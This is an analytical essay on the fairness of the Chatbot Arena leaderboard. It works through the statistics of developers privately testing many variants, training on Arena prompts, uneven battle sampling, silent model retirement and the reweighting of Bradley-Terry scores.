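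The practice seems to be older. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that one company could take the lead twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. Their inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many variants Google tested or whether it chose among them by Arena score.

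### Who knew about it

Singh and colleagues call private testing of many variants an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024.

Each side is partly right. The policy LMSYS published on that date said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them, and that Arena would share the results with them privately. But it explained how to test a model without stating that a company could enter a dozen versions of it. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, and its May 2025 policy did so.

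Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere entered some of those models to investigate Arena, which weakens the comparison. Even if the rule is the same for everyone, it favours companies that know what it allows, and Cohere apparently found out only by asking.

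Arena published results for the experimental Maverick, which was not publicly available. This contradicts a third point in Arena's reply, that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The Decoder reported a similar statement.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model. Each copy's measured score is the model's true score plus a random error that depends on which votes it happens to get. Let F(x) be the probability that one copy scores below x. The best copy scores below x only if all N copies do, which has probability F(x)^N. For two or more copies, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a typical one. In the proof that Singh and colleagues give, the average excess is the area between the two curves:

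E(best) − E(one) = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

If the errors follow a bell curve, publishing the best score from N copies of the same model inflates that score, on average, by the standard deviation of the error times a factor that depends only on N. The factor is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The size of the error depends on the number of votes. After n decisive battles against equally strong opponents, a model's estimated Bradley-Terry strength has a standard error of 2/√n, which is about 347/√n Arena points after multiplying by 400/ln 10. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high on average.

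Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case because they replace the exact factor with √(2 ln N), which is too high for small N. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave about 11 points. Ties may explain part of the remaining difference. If a quarter of the votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the errors shrink and the 14 points from the exact factor fall to about 12. Singh and colleagues and Arena therefore largely agree on how much a developer can gain from luck.

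Real variants are not identical, however. They may differ in their training data or settings, and voters may truly prefer some to others. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, e the standard deviation of the error, and c the factor for N. The winner's measured score is then, on average, c·√(s² + e²) above the average variant. This gain has two parts:

lasting part = c·s²/√(s² + e²)

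luck = c·e²/√(s² + e²)

The lasting part is the winner's real advantage with voters, which remains no matter how many new votes come in. The table shows both parts for variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues. The two middle columns show the gain for identical copies, which is entirely due to luck.

| Variants tested | Identical, 3,000 votes each | Identical, 1,000 votes each | Different, 3,000 votes each: lasting part | Different, 3,000 votes each: luck |
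|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 22 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 25 | 43 | 4 |

When the variants differ in true strength, luck contributes less to the gain, because those differences mostly decide which variant wins. But the total gain is much larger. In November 2026, a gain of 38 points would have lifted the fifteenth model on Text Arena above the first.

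The lasting part is a real gain in appeal to voters, but not necessarily in reasoning. Suppose differences in the variants' reasoning give their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent differences in style give them one of 17, for a combined standard deviation of about 20. When the developer picks the highest-scoring variant, each source contributes to the gain in proportion to its variance, so only about a quarter of the 38 points would come from better reasoning. The rest would come from style, even though the developer had not deliberately tuned any variant to voters' tastes.

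### The dispute over 100 points

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain by drawing the variants' true scores from a bell curve centered on 1,200 points and recording the highest. Testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, according to the main text of the revised paper, but an appendix gives a gain of about 50 points for testing twenty.

Both statements refer to the same figure, but they cannot both be right, because the best of twenty variants scores higher on average than the best of ten from the same distribution. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty requires about 27. Presumably the researchers reran the simulation with a smaller standard deviation and forgot to update the main text.

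Arena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that this choice alone determined the result. The simulation shows how the gain grows with the number of variants, but neither the 100-point nor the 50-point figure measures what any company gained on Arena.

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added that the simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model and mixed real differences between variants with random error. The choice of model matters little, since Bradley-Terry scores based on thousands of votes have errors close to a bell curve. The mixing is more important, because gains from choosing a better variant and gains from random error need different remedies.

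If Arena keeps the old votes, the gain from luck shrinks slowly as new ones arrive, although Arena also argued that it "quickly goes to zero". Suppose the best of 50 identical copies of a model scores 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. After 2,000 more votes, its score is still about 9 points too high, and it would take about 40,000 votes to bring the error down to one point.

In the appendix of the revised paper, Singh and colleagues reply to Arena. They accept that the gain from testing identical copies disappears as votes accumulate, but they consider this case unrealistic. When variants differ, they write, the "selection bias does not vanish". The arithmetic is right, but "bias" is a misleading word for the part of the gain that lasts. If voters really prefer the chosen variant by 38 points, a score that reflects this measures their preferences accurately.

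Arena sees no problem with this part, since helping developers find their best model "is part of a benchmark's job". That argument is good if voters prefer what the developer's customers need, but weaker when people compare companies. Suppose company A's variants score on average 20 points below company B's, and each company's variants have a standard deviation of 20. If A tests ten and publishes the best while B enters one at random, A will on average finish about 9 points ahead. B could have done the same only if it knew it could and had ten variants to test.

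The dispute therefore depends on how much real variants differ in score. Arena has the scores of every private variant and could publish their typical spread without naming a company, but neither its reply nor the technical note includes that figure.

### The Aya-Vision experiment

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

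The paper calls this a notable difference. Arena objected that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which were 27 points for the first copy and about 20 for the second. (Arena gives the second score as 1,054.) With those margins, the difference between the copies was 17 points, give or take 34. Random error alone would make two identical copies differ by 14 points on average, and by 17 or more about a third of the time.

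The comparison of two identical copies still illustrates the gain from luck, since a developer who published only the higher score would be about 8 points above the average of the two. Arena said there was no evidence that the rankings would differ, which is true of the rank spreads, but the plain ranks did differ. The margins of error were also wide, roughly what 600 and 1,200 decisive votes would give, because each copy had few votes. With 3,000 votes each, the average gap between identical copies would be about 7 points, and publishing the higher-scoring one would gain less than 4.

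The second test compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were final candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

A gap of 38 points is harder to attribute to chance, because identical copies would differ by this much only about 3% of the time if the margins were similar to those for the smaller model. After subtracting the expected random error, the gap suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points between versions. This is close to the 20 in the table above and the 27 implied by the revised simulation, but far below the 65 needed to gain 100 points from ten variants.

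But one pair of models provides very little evidence about the size of a spread. The 38-point gap is compatible with almost no real difference or with a spread of well over 100 points. The paper also describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of what the models obtained. If the researchers picked them from several readings over time, the gap exaggerates the difference. A fresh set of votes for both versions would have allowed them to check, but the paper does not report any.

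In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Singh and colleagues still say the experiment shows that developers can raise their scores by withdrawing the lower ones. The results from the identical copies support only a small gain, which new votes would remove. The 32B versions suggest a larger and more lasting gain, but a convincing estimate would need perhaps ten pairs of final candidates from different companies. Singh and colleagues kept their experiment small to take up less of the voters' time.

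### How large a lead has to be

Readers usually don't know how many variants the developer of a new top-ranked model tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) assess a published lead without that number by calculating how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before luck becomes a plausible explanation for the lead.

How much a developer gains from each extra variant depends on whether the variants' errors are correlated. On a test with fixed questions, variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so each extra variant adds less than an independent chance at a lucky score. On Arena, each variant gets different prompts and different voters. Yang and Chen fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 135,632 public battles between 52 models and found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same company.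 Each private variant on Arena is therefore close to an independent chance at a lucky score.

If a developer tested only one version, its lead over a given rival passes the usual one-sided test at 1.64 standard errors. If the developer tested 27 hidden variants with independent errors and published the best, the lead must be about 2.7 standard errors. When both models have 3,000 votes, this raises the required lead from 15 points to 24.

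Most leads near the top of the table Yang and Chen fitted were too small to pass even the usual test. The gap between first and second place, at 2.47 standard errors, passed that test but would not pass one that treats the leader as the best of 27 variants. Those two models were a preview and a finished version from the same company. Another gap near the top, at 3.9 standard errors, passed both tests. Yang and Chen present the Arena analysis only as an illustration. They take the number 27 from the Meta case and do not claim that any of these developers tested that many.

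Their method deals only with luck. A lead that passes shows that voters really prefer at least one of the developer's variants to the rival, but not why. The guarantee also assumes that the developer chose the set of variants in advance. It does not hold if the developer looks at the votes, builds new variants in response and tests again, as a company with months of private access could.

### Fresh votes or full disclosure

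Arena's remedy is to label scores that luck may have inflated. Before the dispute, it published a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. A variant that looked best because of lucky votes could therefore enter the ranking on those same votes. In its reply, Arena proposed marking such scores "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release. LMArena adopted the mark in May 2025.

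The mark was weak because it applied only when more than ten models were in testing at once. The best of ten identical copies with 2,000 votes each scores about 12 points too high, but it would have carried no warning. A developer could also have avoided the mark by testing 27 variants in three groups of nine. The "preliminary" mark that Arena introduced that September has no such threshold, but it stays only until there are "enough fresh votes", and the policy no longer specifies how many that is.

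Luck has meanwhile become a larger concern. Under its 2025 policy, Arena tested public models until they had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the margin of error was already small enough. By April 2026 it had lowered the minimum to 1,000 (Arena, 2026). With 1,000 votes, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would score 22 points too high, compared with 13 at 3,000 votes.

Labeling a score preliminary also doesn't change the score, and companies can advertise it on launch day like any other. Calculating the first official score only from votes cast after the release would work better. Arena's recalculation of Claude Fable 5's scores showed that it can do this. New models would then appear in the table perhaps a few days later.

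Singh and colleagues propose that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw one, and limit the number of private variants, for example to three per company at a time. Arena's current policy does neither. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares that model's test results only with the developer.

Publishing every score would show readers how many variants a company tested and how much they differed. If 27 variants with 3,000 votes each had scores with a standard deviation of about 6 points, the winner was probably lucky. If the standard deviation was 20, most of the winner's lead over the others was real, and readers could ask what voters had liked about it. Fresh votes alone would confirm the winner's appeal but wouldn't reveal that the developer had selected for it.

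There are reasonable objections to full disclosure of variants' scores. Readers have little use for the score of a model they can never try, and a company may not want rivals to see how its unfinished models perform. Some companies might stop testing on Arena and pay their own voters instead. They could also train a reward model on the votes Arena has released and use it to choose among hundreds of variants, so full disclosure on Arena would not end selection for voters' tastes.

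In the example with a standard deviation of 20 points, a limit of three variants would reduce the lasting part of the gain from 38 points to 16. The limit would have to apply to a whole launch. If it applied only to variants tested at the same time, a company could test three a week for nine weeks and still choose from 27. Singh and colleagues propose both versions of the limit in different parts of their paper.

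The best compromise is to base the official score only on votes cast after release, and to publish beside it the number of variants tested and the spread of their scores. Using only new votes would remove the benefit of a lucky score in private testing. The other two figures would show how strongly the company had selected for voters' approval, without revealing any single variant's result. Yang and Chen similarly suggest that leaderboards either ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the set before seeing any results, or confirm the winner's score with separate data. They warn that a number declared by the developer proves little by itself, but this is less of a problem on Arena, which runs the private tests and can count the variants itself.

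## Training on Arena prompts

Each private variant also collects prompts from voters. The developer can keep those prompts after withdrawing the variant and use them to train later models.

### Who receives the prompts

Most prompts reach developers automatically. When a company runs a model on its own servers, Arena has to send each prompt for that model there to get an answer. Under Arena's *Privacy Policy*, the outside companies that supply the models may access personal information that users share. The company does not receive the rival model's answer or the user's vote this way.

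Developers depend on Arena to share the votes. Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena gave a developer up to 20% of the votes from a test of an unreleased model, and offered early access to data on request. The April 2026 policy no longer includes a percentage, but Arena still shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. Since September 2025, LMArena has also offered companies a paid service, *AI Evaluations*, that includes samples of feedback data.

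Singh and colleagues report, from Cohere's own records, that the company automatically logged 567,319 requests from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, but received only 43,729 battles from Arena under the 20% rule over a whole year.

Developers whose models run on someone else's servers have to rely on shared and public data. Two of the public datasets of text battles together contain about 240,000 conversations. Arena had collected more than 82 million votes across all its rankings by June 2026 (Arena, 2026).

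Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the prompts from the number of battles its public models had appeared in. OpenAI received about 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with public weights and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. The two sides were counting different models as open, and adding the public-weight models to the open-source ones gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

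These shares are only a rough guide to who holds the prompts. They apparently leave out battles with private variants, so they understate what companies with many variants received. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The estimates may also overstate what developers of public-weight models received, because those prompts may have gone to another company's servers.

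Companies that have Arena prompts don't necessarily train on them. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do, given how much a high rank is worth, but they have no direct evidence that any particular company did.

### How often prompts come back

Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models had received. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Including near-duplicates raised the figure to 9%. The researchers found near-duplicates by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for pairs with a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

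A larger developer would probably find more matches, because the researchers could search only the prompts sent to Cohere. Repeats were much more common within a single month, and removing them shrank that month's data by 20% on average. But many of those repeats would not have helped anyone train a model. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, published in April 2025, found that users often submit the same prompt several times in a day to see how different models answer.

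That analysis covered 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. About a quarter of each day's prompts had a close match on an earlier day. This is far more than 9%, partly because Arena counted any pair with a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match and searched all earlier days rather than one month.

In June 2025 LMArena estimated that around 70% of prompts each month were new. It concluded that models could not possibly "predict and plan for" the questions they would face. That conclusion is too strong if the other 30% resemble earlier prompts. New prompts can also be similar in kind to earlier ones, such as a request for a cover letter for a different job.

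Some of the repeats are greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data. Others are puzzles that people use to test new models, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". These puzzles surged in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Repeats may therefore be most common when a new model is collecting its first votes.

Even so, exact repeats have a limited effect on a score. Suppose 9% of prompts are repeats, and training on them raises a model's win rate on those prompts from 50% to 70% (an invented figure). The model then wins 51.8% overall, which gives it a score lead of about 13 points. Arena's filter for very common prompts would reduce this lead.

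Developers may gain more from learning what Arena's visitors tend to ask. Singh and colleagues note that one public set of 33,000 Arena conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A developer could use such patterns to decide how much of each kind of training data to include, or to generate similar examples, without training on any voter's prompt. Recent data would be the most useful because the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

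### The fine-tuning experiment

To estimate how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family, training it further on example questions and answers. They made three versions, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

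Each version trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples, so the versions differed in the kind of data but not the amount. The researchers did not try to find the best training settings or data mixture.

They then ran each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

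| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama | Equivalent lead in Arena points | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The third column is calculated from the win rates, as if GPT-4o's judgements were decisive votes.

In their abstract, Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. An increase of 26 percentage points is very large for a change of training data, but the 112% figure makes it sound more dramatic than it is, since the best version only drew level with Llama.

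Most of the gain in win rate came with the first 30% of Arena data. A win rate based on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the choice of prompts can't explain a 19-point jump. The further 7-point rise is less certain, especially because the researchers trained only one model on each mixture.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over to tasks outside Arena. They consider their estimate conservative, because some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used.

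### What the gain could mean

Arena correctly replied that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, with no human votes. But Arena's own team published ArenaHard, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's human rankings, so some gain on Arena seems likely.

The size of that gain is harder to estimate. Even if the two rankings correlate highly across models that developers trained in different ways, they may differ for a model trained on data from the same source as the test. Singh and colleagues call ArenaHard a held-out set, but they do not describe checking whether the Arena training data contained any of its 500 prompts or close copies of them.

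Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human votes. The closest evidence is that FLUX.2-dev rose after Arena trained it on votes, but it is an image model, and the votes were only part of its training.

The experiment also does not show what the model learned from the Arena data. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the example answers, but the paper does not identify who wrote the answers in the Arena examples, which it describes only as samples from battles. If the answers came from the strongest models on Arena, the 70% version had better examples to learn from and might have improved just as much on prompts from other sources.

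Another possibility is that the answers taught the model a style that GPT-4o rates highly. AI judges tend to favor answers that resemble their own, so if many of the Arena answers came from OpenAI's models, GPT-4o may have scored the new versions higher for sounding like it.

A better experiment would use one model to write the example answers for both Arena and non-Arena prompts. Any remaining gain would then have to come from the prompts. The researchers could also replace the Arena data with conversations from a different chatbot. If that raised the ArenaHard score by the same amount, the benefit would come from training on real conversations in general, and a company with its own popular chatbot would have little need for Arena data.

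MMLU scores can't show whether the model improved more generally. Multiple-choice scores depend heavily on knowledge, which a model mostly acquires before fine-tuning, so the Arena examples could have made the model much better at explaining, planning or following instructions without changing its MMLU score. The 30% version scored worst, so the scores also don't fall steadily with more Arena data.

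Singh and colleagues define overfitting as performing well on familiar examples but worse on unfamiliar ones. To show overfitting, they would have needed open-ended prompts from outside Arena. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues refer more cautiously to an "overfitting risk", and the experiment supports this wording.

Even a gain limited to Arena would not necessarily be cheating. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) distinguishes training on a test's actual questions from training on the same kind of task. Training on the kind of task can be a legitimate way to improve a model, and a developer who wants to please users has good reason to train on their preferences. Dominguez-Olmedo considers it unfair when some developers can do much more of this training than others.

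He therefore proposes that Arena release all its data, arguing that limits on how much each company can collect would let those with large collections keep their advantage. In May 2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking, but only some of the prompts and answers. The votes are of little use for training a chatbot without the prompts and answers they refer to. By April 2026 LMArena promised only "a fraction of the data" in its policy.

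Releasing all Arena data would make the competition for votes fairer, although companies that run their own models would still see new prompts first. It wouldn't help people who want to compare how well models reason. If every developer trained heavily on the data, the ranking could become a worse guide to how models perform elsewhere.

### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar prompts

An evaluator can look for this problem by testing a model on Arena prompts and on prompts from elsewhere that match them in subject, language, length and difficulty. People should judge both sets blind. If the developer has versions trained with and without Arena data, the advantage specific to Arena is

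(gain on Arena prompts) − (gain on matched prompts)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the version with Arena data leads the other by 60 points on Arena prompts and by 45 on matched prompts. Most of the improvement then carries over, and 15 points are specific to Arena. Singh and colleagues measured a gain of 204 points on Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, but had no comparable figure for matched prompts.

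Outsiders rarely have two such versions, but they can compare released models. If model A leads model B by 40 points on Arena prompts but only 10 on matched ones, A has an advantage specific to Arena. That advantage could come from training on Arena data. It could also appear because the prompts were poorly matched and A is better at something Arena users often ask for.

Arena could also compare a model's results on new and repeated prompts, by marking each battle whose prompt closely matches one from before the model finished training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends looking beyond familiar questions because a higher score on a contaminated test looks the same as a real improvement. Its suggested checks include withheld variants of the questions and tests written after the training data was collected. For the strawberry puzzle, a variant could ask about "refrigerator", which has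 four r's, not three. A model that gets only "strawberry" right has probably memorised the answer.

Repeated prompts are not typical, however, so a model may do better on them without having seen them. If many of them are puzzles, for example, a strong reasoner will win more often on them. Arena would need to check whether the gap in win rate between repeated and new prompts is larger for models whose developers received a lot of its data than for equally strong models whose developers received little.

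The test also needs many votes. If 9% of prompts are repeats, 3,000 decisive votes include 270 on repeated prompts. The difference between the two win rates then has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or 43 rating points. The test could miss advantages smaller than that, but they would hardly change the ranking, since even a 43-point advantage on repeats would add only about 4 points to the overall score.

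Outsiders can't easily run this comparison because Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes one released set of 128,287 items in which different pairs of models almost never received the same prompt.

Comparing new and repeated prompts would also miss a model that has learned to handle Arena's usual kinds of request, since that skill improves its answers to both. Evaluators can reduce the effect of earlier practice by giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that, on reasoning tasks, the results of this method can depend heavily on which training examples the evaluator chooses. The method also requires fine-tuning every model, which developers of closed models may not allow.

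The comparison with matched prompts from elsewhere needs no such access. Fradkin and colleagues have already assembled part of the data, answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts sampled from Arena. An evaluator could send the same models a matched set of prompts from another source and ask people to judge both sets of answers. Fradkin and colleagues' model for predicting votes would be a poor substitute for those judges because it was trained on most of the Arena prompts.

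## Uneven sampling and retired models

Arena decides how often each model appears in battles, and developers whose models appear more often receive more prompts. Singh and colleagues found that these rates varied widely in early 2025 and that most models in the table had almost stopped appearing in battles. They argue that uneven sampling and model retirement also make the ranking unreliable.

### How often each model appeared

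A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Singh and colleagues estimated these rates from the battles their script opened between January and March 2025, using only days with at least 100 battles. For each company, they reported the highest rate any of its models reached on any day.

| Company | Model | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private variant) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
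| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private variant) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private variant) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private variant) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be due to chance. The two highest rates have margins of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, and Reka's true rate that day was probably between 1% and 8%.

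However, the highest daily rate exaggerates the usual difference between companies. Google had 15 public models and 10 private variants in the sample, while Reka had one model, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high rate. Rates also varied a lot within companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never rose above 4.4%, and Claude 3 Opus, then almost a year old, peaked at 1.7%. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model with public weights, reached 12.6%.

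Much of the variation seems to come from how new a model was. GPT-4.5 reached 34% the day after its release. In its 2025 reply, Arena gave another reason: it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. It added that the biggest companies often have several of the best models.

This policy is sensible for a website that depends on volunteers, who would soon tire of comparing outdated models. It doesn't explain Reka's low rate, since an unreleased variant is new by definition, but that rate is based on five battles in one day.

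Under the policy LMArena published in May 2025, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, the ten highest-scoring models had a weight of 3, and most others had a weight of 1. Suppose the site has one new model, ten leading models and forty others, and picks models in proportion to their weights. The new model appears in about 13% of battles, each leading model in 8% and each of the others in just under 3%. These weights would not produce a rate of 34% unless very few models were competing, so LMArena was probably using different weights that winter.

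Arena has since stopped publishing the weights. The April 2026 version of its policy said that public models typically had an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments such as "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". The October version still allows adjustments but omits that example. Arena also promises that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80% of battles.

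Singh and colleagues want Arena to return to a rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, which favours the pairs whose results are least certain. The chance of showing a pair that has already met n times is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1))

Here v is the estimated variance of the pair's results, so the expression measures how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty about those results. If two pairs have the same variance, one that has met 100 times is about 32 times as likely to appear next as one that has met 1,000 times. The rule does not depend on which company made a model or how high it ranks. Visitors would see more weak models, though, because the rule gives uncertainty about 300th place the same weight as uncertainty about first.

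### Most of the table had stopped competing

Arena can also retire a model, either openly or by cutting its sampling rate to almost nothing. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models took part in an average of 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

The paper describes all 205 as "silently deprecated", but its figures by licence show that this total includes models Arena had listed.

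| Licence | Retired openly | Retired silently | Total retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Public weights | 2.4% | 86.6% | 89% |
| Fully open-source | 0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

The silent share for proprietary models and the zero for open-source models are inferred from the other figures. The paper's main text appears to swap the totals for public-weight and open-source models, so this table corrects them. The percentages imply about 38 openly retired models and 167 silently retired ones. They also match the paper's separate figure of 64% for the share of silently retired models that had public weights or were open-source.

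The corrected number is still large, and proprietary models were less likely to be retired. About 20% of them remained active, compared with 11% of the others. Arena may not have favoured proprietary models, because any rule that retires old or low-scoring models will remove more open ones if open models tend to score lower. Some silent retirements may not have been deliberate. Singh and colleagues point out that daily votes are limited, so giving extra weight to leading models, new models and private variants leaves few battles for the rest.

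Under the May 2025 policy, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three companies offered strictly better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that nobody could check the rule because it was unclear whether one condition was enough and Arena hosted many of the models for free. They suggested retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group instead. That would keep the groups in balance, but it could mean retiring a stronger model from one group while keeping a weaker one from another.

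Arena did adopt a public list of retired models, which it promised from 15 June 2025 and now keeps on GitHub. Its current criteria for retiring a model are looser and don't require a minimum number of votes or a fixed number of better competitors. The policy also doesn't treat a model as retired when its sampling rate falls below a set level, so a model that rarely appears may not be on the list.

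### When extra battles change the order

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but does not raise it. The margin of error is about 12 points with 3,000 decisive votes and about 39 with 300. A rarely shown model is as likely to rank too high by luck as too low.

The reason is that the fit matches each model's total number of wins. If every battle counts equally, this means that for each model i,

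Σⱼ nᵢⱼ·(wᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) = 0

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of battles between models i and j, wᵢⱼ is the share that i won, and pᵢⱼ is the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If the formula is correct, wᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ are equal for every pair at the true strengths, apart from luck, so every term is zero regardless of the number of battles.

If the formula is wrong, no set of strengths makes every term zero. The fit then balances errors on some pairs against errors on others, and pairs with more battles influence the result more.

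Suppose A beats B in 55% of battles, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 80%. These results contain no cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C, but the win rates don't fit the formula. Given A's 55% against B and B's 80% against C, the formula predicts that A beats C in 83% of battles, not 60%. C may be good at a kind of prompt that A handles badly.

If every pair of models meets equally often, B ranks first. Over 100 battles per pair, B wins 125 (45 against A and 80 against C) and A wins 115 (55 against B and 60 against C). If A and B meet more often than the other pairs, A's narrow advantage over B counts for more.

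| A–B battles for each A–C or B–C battle | Leader | Lead over second place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 25 points |
| 2 | A and B tie | 0 points |
| 4 | A | 16 points |
| 10 | A | 27 points |

The tie at two can be checked by hand. If A and B have equal strength, the formula predicts that each wins half of their battles and that both have the same chance of beating C. If A and B meet k times as often as each of the other pairs, A's equation requires that chance to be 0.60 + 0.05k, and B's requires it to be 0.80 − 0.05k. These are equal only when k is 2.

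Arena's 2025 weights were uneven enough to reverse this order. Two leading models with a weight of 3 would meet about three times as often as either would meet any one ordinary model. If A and B were leading models and C an ordinary one, A would rank first by about 10 points unless the fit corrected for the uneven pairing.

Both orders are valid, since A is the better choice for somebody who wants the model most likely to beat any single rival, while B wins more often against the field as a whole. But the site's choice of pairings can determine which model ranks first without readers knowing.

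### What reweighting can fix

Arena's answer is that the fit corrects for the pairing. According to its current policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". The method comes from Chiang and colleagues, who choose the strengths that minimise

Σₜ ℓ(Hₜ, pₜ) / P(Aₜ)

In this sum, t runs over the battles, Aₜ is the pair of models that met, and P(Aₜ) is the probability that the site would choose that pair. Hₜ is the result, which is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and pₜ is the predicted probability that the first model wins. The penalty for a bad prediction is ℓ(h, p) = −h·log p − (1 − h)·log(1 − p).

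Dividing by P(Aₜ) makes each vote from a common pair count for less. Suppose the site shows 4,000 battles between A and B and 1,000 for each of the other two pairs. The probabilities are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so each A–B vote has a weight of 1.5 and every other vote a weight of 6. Each pair then has a total weight of 6,000, and B leads by 25 points, as it does with equal pairing.

Arena's claim is therefore statistically correct for these three models. With enough votes, the reweighted scores approach those that equal pairing would have produced. Without reweighting, the values they approach would change whenever Arena changed its sampling.

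Weighting every pair equally is also a choice, and on a long leaderboard it gives very little weight to battles among the top models. The 427 models listed in November 2026 form 90,951 possible pairs, only 105 of which are between models in the top fifteen. If the leaderboard had battles for every pair, those 105 would carry about 0.1% of the total weight. The order at the top would depend mostly on by how much each leader beats weak models, which few people choosing between the leaders care about.

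Most of those pairs were probably never compared, because Arena retired many older models before the newer ones arrived, so they have no votes to reweight. If Arena had retired C before A arrived, for example, the only results would be A's 55% against B and B's 80% against C. The fit would match both exactly and put A 35 points ahead of B. If the results for A against C were included and all three pairs had equal weight, the fit would put B 25 points ahead of A.

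Reweighting causes a milder problem for pairs that have rarely met. If one pair has met 10 times and another 1,000 times, each vote on the rare pair counts 100 times as much. A few careless voters could then move the score noticeably, so reweighting corrects what the score measures but makes it less precise. When LMArena released its ranking code, it described reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly, but giving a small sample more weight doesn't add information to it.

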